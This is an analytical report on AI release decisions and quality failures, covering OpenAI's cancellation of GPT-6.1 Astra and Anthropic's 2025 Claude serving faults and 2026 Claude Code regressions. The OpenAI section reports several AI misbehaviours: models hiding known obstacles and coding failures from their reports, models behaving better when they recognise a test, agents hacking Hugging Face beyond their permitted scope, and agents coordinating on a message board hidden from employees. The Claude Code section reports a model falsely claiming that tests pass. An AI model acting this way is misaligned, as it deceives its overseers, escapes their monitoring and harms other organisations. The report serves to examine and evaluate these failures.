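Jain is the only official Pearl quotes on the decision. Pearl attributes the cancellation to OpenAI as a whole and names no person or committee behind it, so Jain's part in making it is unclear. *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception* (Davis, 2026), a short note on the newspaper's article, adds that OpenAI planned to investigate the failures, strengthen its monitoring and use the same base model for further research. The cancellation did not cover the whole 6.1 series. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026),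 published on October 26, presents safety tests of a sibling model, GPT-6.1 Terra.

### How OpenAI tests honesty and authorization

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety testing dated September 3, has sections on obeying restrictions and on avoiding deception of users, so tests for both behaviors existed before the cancellation. The restriction tests check whether the model respects warnings and the decisions of an automatic reviewer, and whether it leaves a honeypot, or planted temptation, alone while it struggles with a difficult hacking exercise. The deception tests cover dishonesty in coding work and the model's behavior when its search tool is broken.

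When it launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also reported results from a newer test of scope, which it had built after its own AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models and data. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model tested without its production safeguards.

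Jain's description of the two failed evaluations fits the subjects of these tests, but they may have been different tests. If the Hugging Face test was one of them, GPT-6.1 Astra could not have improved on its predecessor's score, because its predecessor had exceeded its scope in 0% of cases. A single overreach would have been enough to block GPT-6.1 Astra under a rule that forbade any regression, but it might have passed under a rule that allowed, say, 2%. The word "regressed" does not show how large the decline was or what rule OpenAI applied to it.

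This uncertainty matters more because of the next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, about seven weeks after the cancellation became public. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section called "Blocker Deception". A blocker is an obstacle that prevents an agent from finishing its work. According to OpenAI's summary of the results, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller companion, Sol, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work.

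Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites a report in the technology publication The New Stack that OpenAI's tests found the model twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen warns that the headline does not identify the model used for comparison. The starting rate also matters, since a rise from 1% to 2% would be a smaller problem than one from 20% to 40%.

OpenAI thus cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly for deception and soon released another model that was less forthcoming than GPT-6 Astra about its own failures. The two decisions may still be consistent, since GPT-6.1 Astra's decline could have been much larger than the released model's, or its disregard for authorization could have been the deciding factor. In the summary that Mowshowitz reproduces, OpenAI compares the new models with GPT-6 Astra but gives no score at which it would have refused to launch.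 Without such a threshold and the cancelled model's scores, nobody outside the company can tell whether it applied the same standard to both.

Test results also become harder to interpret as models improve. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores may therefore conceal a decline, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than in real work. If he is right, launch thresholds based on test scores will miss some failures of honesty, and people who use the model for ordinary tasks will have to find them.

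### Did the promises of 2025 lead to the cancellation?

The documents show that OpenAI changed its policy. In April 2025, the company mainly used its deception evaluations to track progress, and in May it promised to treat deception as grounds for blocking a launch. By September 2026, OpenAI's listed safeguards for GPT-6 Astra included "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". That same month, it cancelled a model after a decline in an evaluation of honest reporting. Such a decline alone would not have stopped a launch under the process the postmortem describes.

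One would expect that sequence if the promises had worked, but also if OpenAI had ignored them for a year and then tightened its rules after the events of summer 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that before the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI's agents had worked together for months and left one another notes on a message board that employees did not know about. The company paused training for two weeks and expanded its monitoring, which had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest.

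Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also found that the forthcoming Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. OpenAI restarted its large training run on August 28, after new safety and security requirements took effect. It wrote that preparing Astra for release had required stronger protections against unauthorized actions.

These events explain the concern with authorization better than the GPT-4o episode does. The GPT-4o postmortem lists hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as blocking problems, but not agents that exceed their permissions. That danger became pressing once models could operate other people's software for hours. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into another firm's systems, so the company had an obvious reason to withhold a model that was worse at staying within scope, regardless of its promises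 about flattery.

Canceling GPT-6.1 Astra may have been easier because GPT-6 Astra was only a few weeks old, so OpenAI still had a new flagship to offer customers. Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public. That could make a company more cautious, since another incident would alarm investors, or push it to launch faster, since investors also want growth. The reporting does not show which pressure was stronger, or whether either affected the decision.

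OpenAI's other launches since the postmortem give mixed evidence. In July 2025 it delayed an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the need to review "high-risk areas". The company was evidently willing to postpone a launch, but the delay is poor evidence of a new attitude to behavior because safety tests could already block a launch before the GPT-4o episode.

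In December 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Instant, which did worse than GPT-5.1 Instant on a test of jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety rules. OpenAI attributed some of the errors to faulty grading and others to a real regression on requests about illicit activity, which it said it would investigate for later updates. It again saw declines in jailbreak resistance with the GPT-6.2 models, and adjusted what they refuse before launching them. OpenAI has thus responded to measured regressions by canceling one model, repairing others and releasing another with the fault disclosed. All of these outcomes are compatible with its promise to consider behavior as a blocking concern, so outsiders can't easily test whether it is keeping that promise.

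The commitment to act on qualitative signals even when the metrics look good was the part of the promise that responded most directly to the GPT-4o failure. The GPT-6.1 Astra case does not test that commitment because, according to public accounts, the safety staff had two evaluations with bad results, and nobody had to stop a launch on an impression alone. Testers may also have disliked the model, or complaints from earlier testers may have led to the evaluations, but neither is on record.

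OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the rule in force in September 2026, the name of the office that applied it, and the cancelled model's scores alongside those of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. A list of launches that testers had questioned since May 2025, with the outcome of each, would be even more informative. Independent researchers cannot run their own tests on GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI never released it to the public.

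### The cost of a tester's veto

The GPT-4o episode is not enough to show that expert testers should have a veto. The testers were right in that case, which favors a veto, but the postmortem covers only that one failed update. It does not report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that later proved harmless, and that figure is needed to estimate how often a veto would block a harmless update.

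Suppose a company prepares 100 updates, of which 10 would do serious harm. Its testers feel uneasy about 8 of the harmful updates and 27 of the 90 harmless ones. If they had an absolute veto, they would stop 35 releases, 27 of them harmless. The veto would still be worthwhile if releasing a harmful update did more than about 3.4 times as much damage as blocking a harmless one (27 divided by 8). The ratio could easily be higher than that for a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use, some of them for advice in a crisis, but probably not for a tool that suggests names for spreadsheet columns.

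When a company stops a good update, users miss its benefits. The April 2025 update was meant to bring fresher data and better use of memory. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, users went without a more persistent agent and waited until mid-November for the next flagship. Testers who have spent months with one version may also dislike any change of tone, and a few specialists in one company cannot represent everyone who uses the product. If testers can stop a launch without giving reasons, developers may learn to satisfy testers' preferences at the expense of users'.

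Expert reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra differed sharply from its benchmark results. The Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 reported in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026) that the entrepreneur Matt Shumer called the model practically unusable eight minutes after its release. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who is usually patient with new models, found it very unstable and odd. But the model came second on a broad capability index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with 62 points against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It cost an average of $4 per task, compared with $26.54 for Claude Fable 5.2.

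Giving such critics a veto would have kept a capable and much cheaper model from people for whom it works well. But their criticism had some basis, since developers also complained that the model communicated poorly, and OpenAI's own tests had found that it was more likely to omit obstacles from its reports.

A delay usually affects everyone a little, while a bad release that follows from ignoring testers can seriously harm a few people, such as a user in distress whose worst idea the model encourages. A rollback cannot undo conversations that have already happened, and it works only if the company still controls the model. When OpenAI delayed its open-weight model, its researcher Aidan Clark explained that "This one can't be deprecated", since people keep the copies they have downloaded. The case for acting on a vague doubt is strongest for releases that cannot be withdrawn.

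A temporary hold would avoid most of the drawbacks of an absolute veto. A tester who felt that something was wrong could pause the launch for a fixed period, perhaps a week, but would have to collect examples during that time. The GPT-4o testers could have gathered 50 conversations in which a user was angry, mistaken or about to do something rash, and asked colleagues to compare the old and new models' answers without knowing which was which. If the new model endorsed bad plans more often, the company would have had a measurement to weigh against the A/B test. If there was no difference, it could have launched the model a week late.

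Such a hold might still have failed, because the testers had not identified sycophancy and might have collected examples of an awkward tone instead. If the evidence is still ambiguous when the week ends, someone has to decide what to do, and it would help if that person's success did not depend on the launch date. It would also help to record each hold and its outcome. After a few dozen releases, the company would know how often its testers' unease had been justified and could adjust the testers' power to delay a launch.

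## Three serving faults in Claude, August to September 2025

A model's answers can get worse even when its weights haven't changed, because they also depend on the software and hardware that run it. Three faults of this kind affected Anthropic's Claude models in August and early September 2025. Anthropic describes them in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025).

People often complain that a model has got worse since its launch. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, notes that many of these complaints turn out to be unfounded. He also records a 2024 reply to such complaints about Claude 3, in which Anthropic's Jason Clinton said that every server loaded the same unchanging file and ran exactly the same software, so he could see no way for quality to drift.

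That argument depends on the servers being alike. By the summer of 2025, Anthropic ran Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, each of which needed its own optimizations. Customers could reach the models through Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI, and Anthropic aimed to give them all the same quality. It therefore had to check any change to the serving software on every combination of chip and configuration. Version pinning gave customers no protection, because a developer who had pinned a product to Claude Sonnet 4 kept the same weights but could still get worse answers.

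| Fault | What users could see | Models and dates | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Worse answers, often throughout a conversation | Sonnet 4, from August 5; Anthropic began deploying the fix on September 4 and finished on September 18 | All three |
| Stray characters | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or syntax errors in code | All from August 25: the two Opus models (4 and 4.1) until August 28, Sonnet 4 until September 2 | Anthropic's own |
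| Compiler | Unlikely words where a likely one belonged | Haiku 3.5, from August 25 or 26 to September 4; probably also some requests to Opus 3 (until September 12) and Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own |

### Short requests on long-context servers

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. In August 2025 Anthropic was preparing to offer a window of one million tokens and had configured separate servers for it. On August 5, its routing software began sending some shorter Sonnet 4 requests to those servers, which answered them less well. McAllister does not explain why the long-context configuration harmed short requests.

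At first the error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, when the fault was already three weeks old, Anthropic made a routine change to its load balancing, which spreads requests across servers. The change unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Misrouting was much rarer on the other platforms, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

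The routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages usually went to the server that had answered the first request. Many online services work this way so that a server can reuse what it has already processed. Suppose that 1,000 people each have a 20-message conversation, and 1% of the messages go to the wrong servers. If the router chose a server afresh for each message, about 182 people would receive at least one bad answer, and nearly all of them would receive only one or two. If it chose once per conversation, 10 people would receive 20 bad answers each. The total is about 200 bad answers in both cases, but with sticky routing, a few people would reasonably conclude that the model was broken while everyone else found it normal.

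The share of requests also understates how many people encountered the fault. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. They send many messages, so they had many chances to be misrouted. This figure includes both people who received a single poor answer and people who lost an afternoon's work, and Anthropic did not publish how many were in each group.

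### Stray characters in answers and code

On August 25, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its TPU servers. An optimization meant to speed up the servers then occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never have appeared in context. The answer to a question in English could have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code could contain an obvious syntax error.

A Thai word in an English paragraph is easy to recognize as a fault and report, unlike a general impression that the model has become less intelligent. But when the model is working as an agent, the user may never see the error. If Claude Code writes a line with a stray symbol, the program fails to run, and the agent reads the error message and corrects the line. The user still gets working code, but it takes a little longer and uses more tokens.

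### The loss of the most probable token

The compiler fault affected how the serving software chooses each token. A model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. To avoid nonsense, Anthropic uses top-p sampling. The software keeps the most probable tokens, in order, until their probabilities add up to a threshold, usually 0.99 or 0.999, and draws only from those. It finds the top tokens with an operation called top-k, which returns a preset number, *k*, of the most probable tokens.

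This ranking is slow on TPUs because a Claude model is too large for one chip. Anthropic spreads each model over dozens of chips, which must exchange data before the software can rank all the tokens. Anthropic therefore used an approximate top-k, which is faster but can make mistakes among the least probable tokens. These mistakes seldom matter because the software would rarely pick those tokens anyway. In August 2025, however, the operation sometimes dropped the most probable token.

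Suppose a shop's assistant has written "You can return the jacket within", and the model gives "30" a probability of 97%, "14" a probability of 2% and "60" a probability of 1%. If the software drops "30" from the options, it will choose "14" about two times in three and "60" the rest of the time. The customer then reads a fluent sentence with the wrong deadline, even though the model gave the right one by far the highest probability.

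The fault appeared when engineers tried to repair an older one. In December 2024 they had found that their TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature, the setting for randomness, was zero. They deployed a workaround, and in August 2025 they traced the cause to numerical precision. The software calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, which keeps two or three significant digits, while the TPU's processor natively uses a 32-bit format, which keeps about seven. By default, XLA, which compiles the program for the chip, may convert some steps to the 32-bit format to save time.

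Two steps that should have agreed on the most probable token could therefore use differently rounded numbers. In a simplified example, one step records the highest probability as 0.4127 and another as 0.413. A search for a token with the recorded maximum probability then finds nothing, and the most probable token is excluded.

On August 26, Anthropic deployed new sampling code that dealt with this mismatch. The engineers believed they had removed the cause, so they also removed the workaround, which had been hiding a separate bug in the approximate top-k. That bug gave completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). It appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

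Anthropic eventually replaced the approximate top-k with an exact one, whose performance penalty had become much smaller, and moved more of the calculation to the 32-bit format, accepting a small loss of efficiency. The corrected operation can include or exclude slightly different tokens near the top-p threshold, so the fix slightly changed the models' behavior without changing their weights. McAllister says some users may benefit from adjusting their top-p setting.

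### Why diagnosis took weeks

Anthropic took 30 days to deploy a fix for the routing fault, but only eight to remove the stray characters from Sonnet 4. The symptoms probably explain much of the difference. In early August, users reported only that answers seemed worse, and Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from the usual complaints. It began investigating in late August, when the reports grew more frequent and persistent.

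By then the faults overlapped. One person saw Thai characters in answers from Opus 4.1, another found Sonnet 4 unusually poor at coding for a whole session, and a third used Sonnet 4 through Vertex AI and noticed nothing. These reports seemed to contradict each other if engineers assumed a single cause. Some users suspected that Anthropic was secretly reducing quality when its servers were busy, which the company denied ever doing. The suspicion was understandable because the service had also had capacity problems in July and August, as Anthropic's head of reliability, Todd Underwood, acknowledged in a statement quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

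Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline that users described. Before releasing a change, the company normally ran benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks, and tried the change on a small canary group. McAllister attributes the evaluations' failure to detect the decline partly to Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes. A coding benchmark that checks only whether the final program works gives full marks to an agent that made an error and then fixed it. The evaluations were also noisy, and Anthropic concluded that it had relied on them too much. Misrouting also affected only a small share of requests, and an average over all requests can hide a severe loss for a few users.

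The company also had no systematic way to connect complaints with recent changes. Negative reports rose sharply on August 29, the day of the load-balancing change, but staff did not immediately link the two because the change was routine. Marking every deployment on a chart of daily complaints would have made the matching dates easier to see, but it would not have identified the underlying fault, which had begun on August 5.

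Engineers found it hard to examine the bad answers because Anthropic's privacy and security controls limit how and when staff may look at conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. The controls protect people who give Claude confidential code or describe their illnesses to it. But an engineer who cannot see the failed request may be unable to reproduce the failure, especially when the outcome also depends on what else the server was doing, as it did with the compiler fault.

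Staff can learn a good deal without reading conversations. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex that autumn. The team improved a feedback command so that engineers could trace a user-reported conversation to the exact hardware that had processed it. They also built statistical models of how user retention varied with the hardware, server cluster, software version and other features of a request. Tests on each type of hardware showed slightly worse performance on some older machines. The retention data partly supported this finding, and OpenAI removed those machines.

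OpenAI found another fault like Anthropic's in the code that restricts which tokens the model may choose. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, it made Codex switch languages mid-sentence. But the investigation found no single large cause for the complaints, and Tibo attributes part of them to other changes in the product and in how people used it. Serving faults can explain some reports of a declining model, but a rise in complaints is weak evidence of a serving fault until somebody has compared the servers.

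Anthropic also diagnosed the faults model by model. An early status notice quoted by Willison describes a 56.5-hour decline in Opus 4.1, which ended on August 28 when Anthropic rolled back an update to its serving software. The dates match those of the stray-character fault, but Sonnet 4 had that fault until September 2. Anthropic undid the change behind the compiler fault for Haiku 3.5 on September 4, but for Opus 3 only on September 12, after noticing that user reports fitted the same bug. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's log of updates to users during the incident, had described that issue as resolved on September 9. A team rolling back a serving change needs a record of every model and platform that received it.

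### Which remedies fit which faults

Anthropic announced that it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. This is most useful against the routing fault, which an evaluation can detect only if its requests pass through the router as customers' requests do, rather than going directly to a correctly configured test server. But at a misrouting rate of 0.8%, very few test requests would have reached the wrong server, so these evaluations would more likely have revealed the fault after August 29 than on August 5. To find it early, engineers would have needed to compare separate scores for each group of servers.

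InfoQ quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was surprised that there seemed to be no unit tests, which check small pieces of code in isolation. He objected that Anthropic's remedies just relied more on evaluations. His criticism is persuasive for routing, because the correct result is known in advance. A short request should go to a standard server. A test of that rule, or an alert whenever a short request reached a long-context server, could have exposed the error when it affected 0.8% of requests, without anyone having to judge the quality of an answer.

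The criticism is weaker for the compiler fault. A test could have compared the approximate top-k with an exact ranking, but Anthropic's example of the bug gave correct results on CPUs. Engineers would have had to test on TPUs with the batch sizes and model configurations used in production, and the bug might still have disappeared when they ran the operation alone.

Anthropic also developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish a working implementation from a broken one. McAllister does not describe what they measure, but if they examine individual tokens, they should suit the compiler fault well, because they would detect the lost token before Claude could recover from it. A token-level test has to tolerate the small numerical differences that normally arise between chips, but a token with a 97% probability should not disappear on any of them. The switch to an exact top-k removes the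 known bug but does not protect against a different fault elsewhere in the serving software.

Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. The check would probably have caught the stray Thai and Chinese text before release, if the test produced enough output for a rare error to appear. It would miss a wrong English word or a misplaced bracket caused by the same configuration. It also has to allow foreign characters when a request calls for them, such as a translation into Thai.

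Anthropic promised better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening their privacy. These tools would have shortened all three faults but not prevented them, because they are used only after someone has received a bad answer. They would probably have helped most after August 29, when Anthropic had many reports and no clear way to sort them. OpenAI went further during its Codex investigation and moved all its employees onto the same setup as its customers, so staff could encounter the same faults and report them with fewer privacy obstacles.

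Extra checks also use computing capacity, though sometimes only a little. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* reports that an integrity check added to the company's serving software for open models reduced the amount of work its servers could handle by less than 1%. The check raised p95 latency, the response time that 95% of requests do not exceed, by a similarly small amount. Those measurements come from one mid-sized model, and continuous quality evaluations would use more capacity because the model has to generate whole answers.

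Test coverage also depends on where the requests enter the system. Tests sent directly to Anthropic's API would cover its routing and token selection but miss the instructions and conversation handling in Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) explains that Claude Code's quality declined again in 2026 because of product changes that did not affect the API.

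## Three product changes in Claude Code, March to April 2026

Between March 4 and April 20, 2026, three changes to Claude Code's application layer made it worse at programming for some users. Anthropic explained them in a postmortem on April 23. The company had lowered Claude's default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning from some sessions, and told Claude to write shorter messages. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, two related products, but not the API or the serving software, where the 2025 faults had been.

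| Change | In force | Models | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those left on the default setting |
| Repeated clearing of old reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those resumed after more than an hour |
| Length limit in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Those using the new prompt |

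Suppose three programmers compare their experiences of Claude Code on April 18. The first starts a new session for every small task and never changes the settings. She found that Claude Code got worse on March 4 and recovered on April 7. The second always selects high effort, so he had no trouble until March 26. He also leaves sessions open overnight, and from that date Claude was forgetful for two weeks. The third selects high effort and never resumes an old session, and noticed a decline only on April 16. Together, their complaints make it look as if the product has been getting worse for six weeks with no consistent symptom.

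Anthropic began investigating the reports in early March but could not at first distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its staff's own use of Claude Code nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. In its published guidance on evaluating agents, Anthropic warns that teams without evaluations are "flying blind" when users say an agent feels worse, but in March it was in much the same position even with evaluations.

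### The lower reasoning default

Claude Code sends an effort setting with each request. At higher effort the model reasons for longer, which usually improves its work but takes more time and uses more tokens. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, it set the default to high. Some users complained that Claude occasionally reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much faster answers on most tasks, without the occasional very long wait. The company made medium the default and explained the change in a dialog inside the product.

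Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added startup notices and a visible effort selector, but most people stayed on medium. On April 7, Anthropic dropped medium as the default. Opus 4.7 now defaults to xhigh, a level above high, and the other models default to high.

This change was a product tradeoff that users rejected. The software did what its developers intended, and their evaluations had predicted a small loss of quality, but they misjudged how much users would mind. An offline evaluation can measure the quality lost and the seconds saved, but not whether customers care more about quality or speed. The other two changes were more familiar kinds of mistakes. The clearing bug made the program do something nobody had designed, and the length limit had an unexpected side effect on code quality.

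Users' behavior after the change is also hard to interpret. Many people never change a default, so the large number who stayed on medium may not have preferred it. The complaints probably came mostly from people with difficult work, who had the most to lose, and Anthropic has not published how many users were happy with faster answers. In the Hacker News discussion of Anthropic's postmortem, one commenter asked why the company had not fixed the interface instead. A better progress display would have stopped the interface from looking frozen, but it would not have reduced the wait or the token use.

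Accounts differ on how openly Anthropic made the change. A spokesperson said the changelog had listed it, according to Fortune (2026), while *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a blog post on the incident, says users were never told.

 Someone who closed the dialog without reading it could sincerely remember no announcement.

Many users suspected that Anthropic had weakened Claude to cut costs or to free computing capacity for its Mythos model. On April 16, Axios reported that the company acknowledged lowering the default but denied both motives. The postmortem attributes the change to long waits and users' usage limits, and no public evidence settles the question.

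### A bug that kept discarding reasoning

Claude Code normally keeps Claude's reasoning in the conversation history so the model can see on later turns why it made an earlier edit. Claude Code resends this history with every message. Prompt caching makes that affordable because the provider can reuse text it has already processed if the new request begins with the same text. The provider deletes the stored text after a period of inactivity.

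A person who returns after more than an hour therefore has to wait while the system processes the whole conversation again. In an extreme case, that could be 900,000 tokens, according to a comment by Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team reported in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes*. On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to shorten such requests by clearing old reasoning once, when the user came back. Claude Code was then supposed to resume sending the full reasoning history, but it kept clearing old reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session.

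Suppose a programmer is using Claude Code to correct an online shop's delivery charges.

| Turn | Her request | Earlier reasoning sent with it | Cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find out why parcels to Madeira cost too little | None yet | Empty |
| 2 | Add the missing surcharge | From turn 1 | Reused |
| 3, after a 90-minute lunch | Do the same for the Azores | From turn 2 only, as intended | Expired |
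| 4 | Write tests for both destinations | From turn 3 only | Lost from turn 2 onward, where the text has changed |
| 5 | Fix a test that is wrong by one cent | From turn 4 only | Lost from turn 3 onward |

During turn 3, Claude notices that the shop's invoicing program uses the same rounding function and decides to leave that function alone. By turn 5, the conversation still contains Claude's edits but not this reasoning. Claude changes the function, the test passes, and the shop starts sending out wrong invoices. If the programmer types a correction while Claude is still running a command, her message starts a new turn, and Claude also loses its reasoning from the turn she interrupted. Anthropic believes the lost caching explains separate reports of usage limits running out too quickly.

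The faulty change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and dogfooding, in which a company's staff use their own product. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran on Anthropic's servers for staff only and involved message queuing. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public build. They needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

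The fault appeared only on the second message after a long break, so a test had to send at least two messages after resuming an old session to catch it. A test that sent one message and checked that the old reasoning was gone would have passed, because clearing it was correct at that point.

Some people work in such stale sessions every day, though Anthropic called them a corner case. Willison, in a note on Anthropic's postmortem, counted 11 of them open on his computer and estimated that he spends more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones. Even the intended design had a drawback for people like him, since it would have removed some of Claude's reasoning whenever they resumed a session after a lunch break.

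After the incident, Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer on the changes that caused the bug. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant repositories, but missed it with Opus 4.6. The result is encouraging, but it concerns one bug that engineers already knew about, and Anthropic did not report how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

### The length limit and prompt ablation

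Opus 4.7 writes more than its predecessor, which helps on hard problems but uses more tokens. While preparing Claude Code for the new model, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested the line internally for several weeks, saw no regression in the evaluations it had chosen, and released it with Opus 4.7 on April 16.

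During the investigation, engineers used ablation: they deleted a line from the prompt and compared evaluation scores with and without it to measure its effect. They used a broader set of evaluations than before the release. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit on April 20. A Reddit user cited by InfoQ claimed that the verbosity instructions were still in the system prompt after Anthropic announced their removal.

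The extra evaluations mattered because a 25-word limit may hurt long repairs, where Claude would otherwise write out what it had learned before the next step, without affecting simple ones. Anthropic has not said which evaluation showed the drop, what its tasks were, or whether 3% means three percentage points. A team that runs many evaluations should expect a few scores to fall by chance, but a similar drop on two models makes chance a less likely explanation.

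Small test sets would have been very unlikely to detect the 3% loss. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) ran Opus 5 on 45 programming tasks with various Claude Code settings. The model passed 35 to 36 tasks in the control runs and between 34 and 37 with every setting. On 45 tasks, a 3% loss is about one task, which is no more than the difference between control runs.

Ablating single lines can also miss interactions between them. If a prompt contains two instructions to be brief, deleting either one may change nothing because the other still has its effect, and an engineer could wrongly conclude that both are harmless. In this case, Anthropic found that the length limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. To find such interactions, engineers have to remove lines in groups as well as one at a time, which takes many more runs.

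### Laurenzo's analysis of session logs

In early April, Stella Laurenzo, whom LeadDev identifies as a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, complained on Claude Code's public issue tracker that recent updates had made the tool unusable for complex engineering. She cited Ben Vanik's analysis of session logs, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), which is the most detailed outside evidence. It covers 6,852 session files, 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning from January 30 to April 1, mostly from work on a compiler.

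| Measure | January 30 to February 12 | February 13 to March 7 | March 8 to 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files that Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Some critics dismissed the report because Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it from these logs. That objection is weak for the counts in the table, since a simple program can count reads and edits. The comparison between periods is a bigger problem. The percentages imply that the early period contains only about 1,200 edits, compared with almost 15,000 in the last. The work also changed, from one to three sessions at a time in February to often more than five by early March, spread over ten projects. The logs are therefore not enough to distinguish a change in Claude Code from a change in what people were asking it to do.

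Vanik also counted phrases, such as "should I continue?", that Claude used to stop work too early or avoid responsibility for a failure. A script found 173 of them in the 17 days after March 8 and none before. But he had compiled the list from incidents in the bad period, so the script was more likely to find matches there than in the earlier period.

The postmortem supports the general complaint but only some of its details. The lower effort default could have contributed to the decline from March 4, in sessions that used the default. The clearing bug fits the reports of forgetfulness, but it began a week before the logs end, and the length limit was introduced after they end. Most of the fall in reading happened before any of the three changes, so they cannot explain it. In the week of February 16, Claude was already reading only 2.8 files per edit.

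Vanik argued that Anthropic had cut Claude's reasoning and then hidden the cut. Between March 5 and 12, Claude Code stopped showing users the text of the reasoning. Cherny replied that this affected only the display. Vanik estimated that the median length of reasoning had already fallen by 67% by late February, so hiding the text could not have caused the drop, although it made the drop harder to see.

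Adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason on each turn, is a better candidate for February. *Thinking Depth Regression* dates its introduction to February 9. The post also quotes Cherny, who found that in another user's sessions, already set to high effort, Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented details such as a version number. Cherny said Anthropic was investigating. The postmortem two weeks later does not mention adaptive thinking, so outsiders do not know whether Anthropic ruled it out.

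### The promised controls

Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the exact public build of Claude Code. *Model-Specific Tuning and A/B Testing*, a study of Claude Code's source code, found prompt instructions only in the staff version. One told Claude to report failed tests honestly, after engineers had measured a false-claim rate of 29–30% in a model internally named Capybara. Staff with that instruction could have found Claude more reliable than customers did.

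Employees who used the public build would get the same defaults and prompts as customers. That would probably not have been enough to find the clearing bug, because the display change hid it in public builds too. One person also cannot notice a 3% drop in quality. Staff still need an early version to try new features. In a July 2026 interview, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu of Anthropic said that features go to employees first and reach the public only if enough employees keep using them. The company can do both kinds of testing by dividing its staff between the two builds.

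Anthropic also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue the ablations. Of the promised remedies, this one fits its fault best, because a broader evaluation found the harm from the length limit. By July the prompt had a named owner who had to approve every change, and different models had different prompts. For the newest models, the team had cut the prompt by 80%, which left fewer lines to test. Wu said the team was also writing evaluations for annoying behavior, such as stopping after two of five parts to ask whether to go on. Vanik's script was already detecting this behavior in March.

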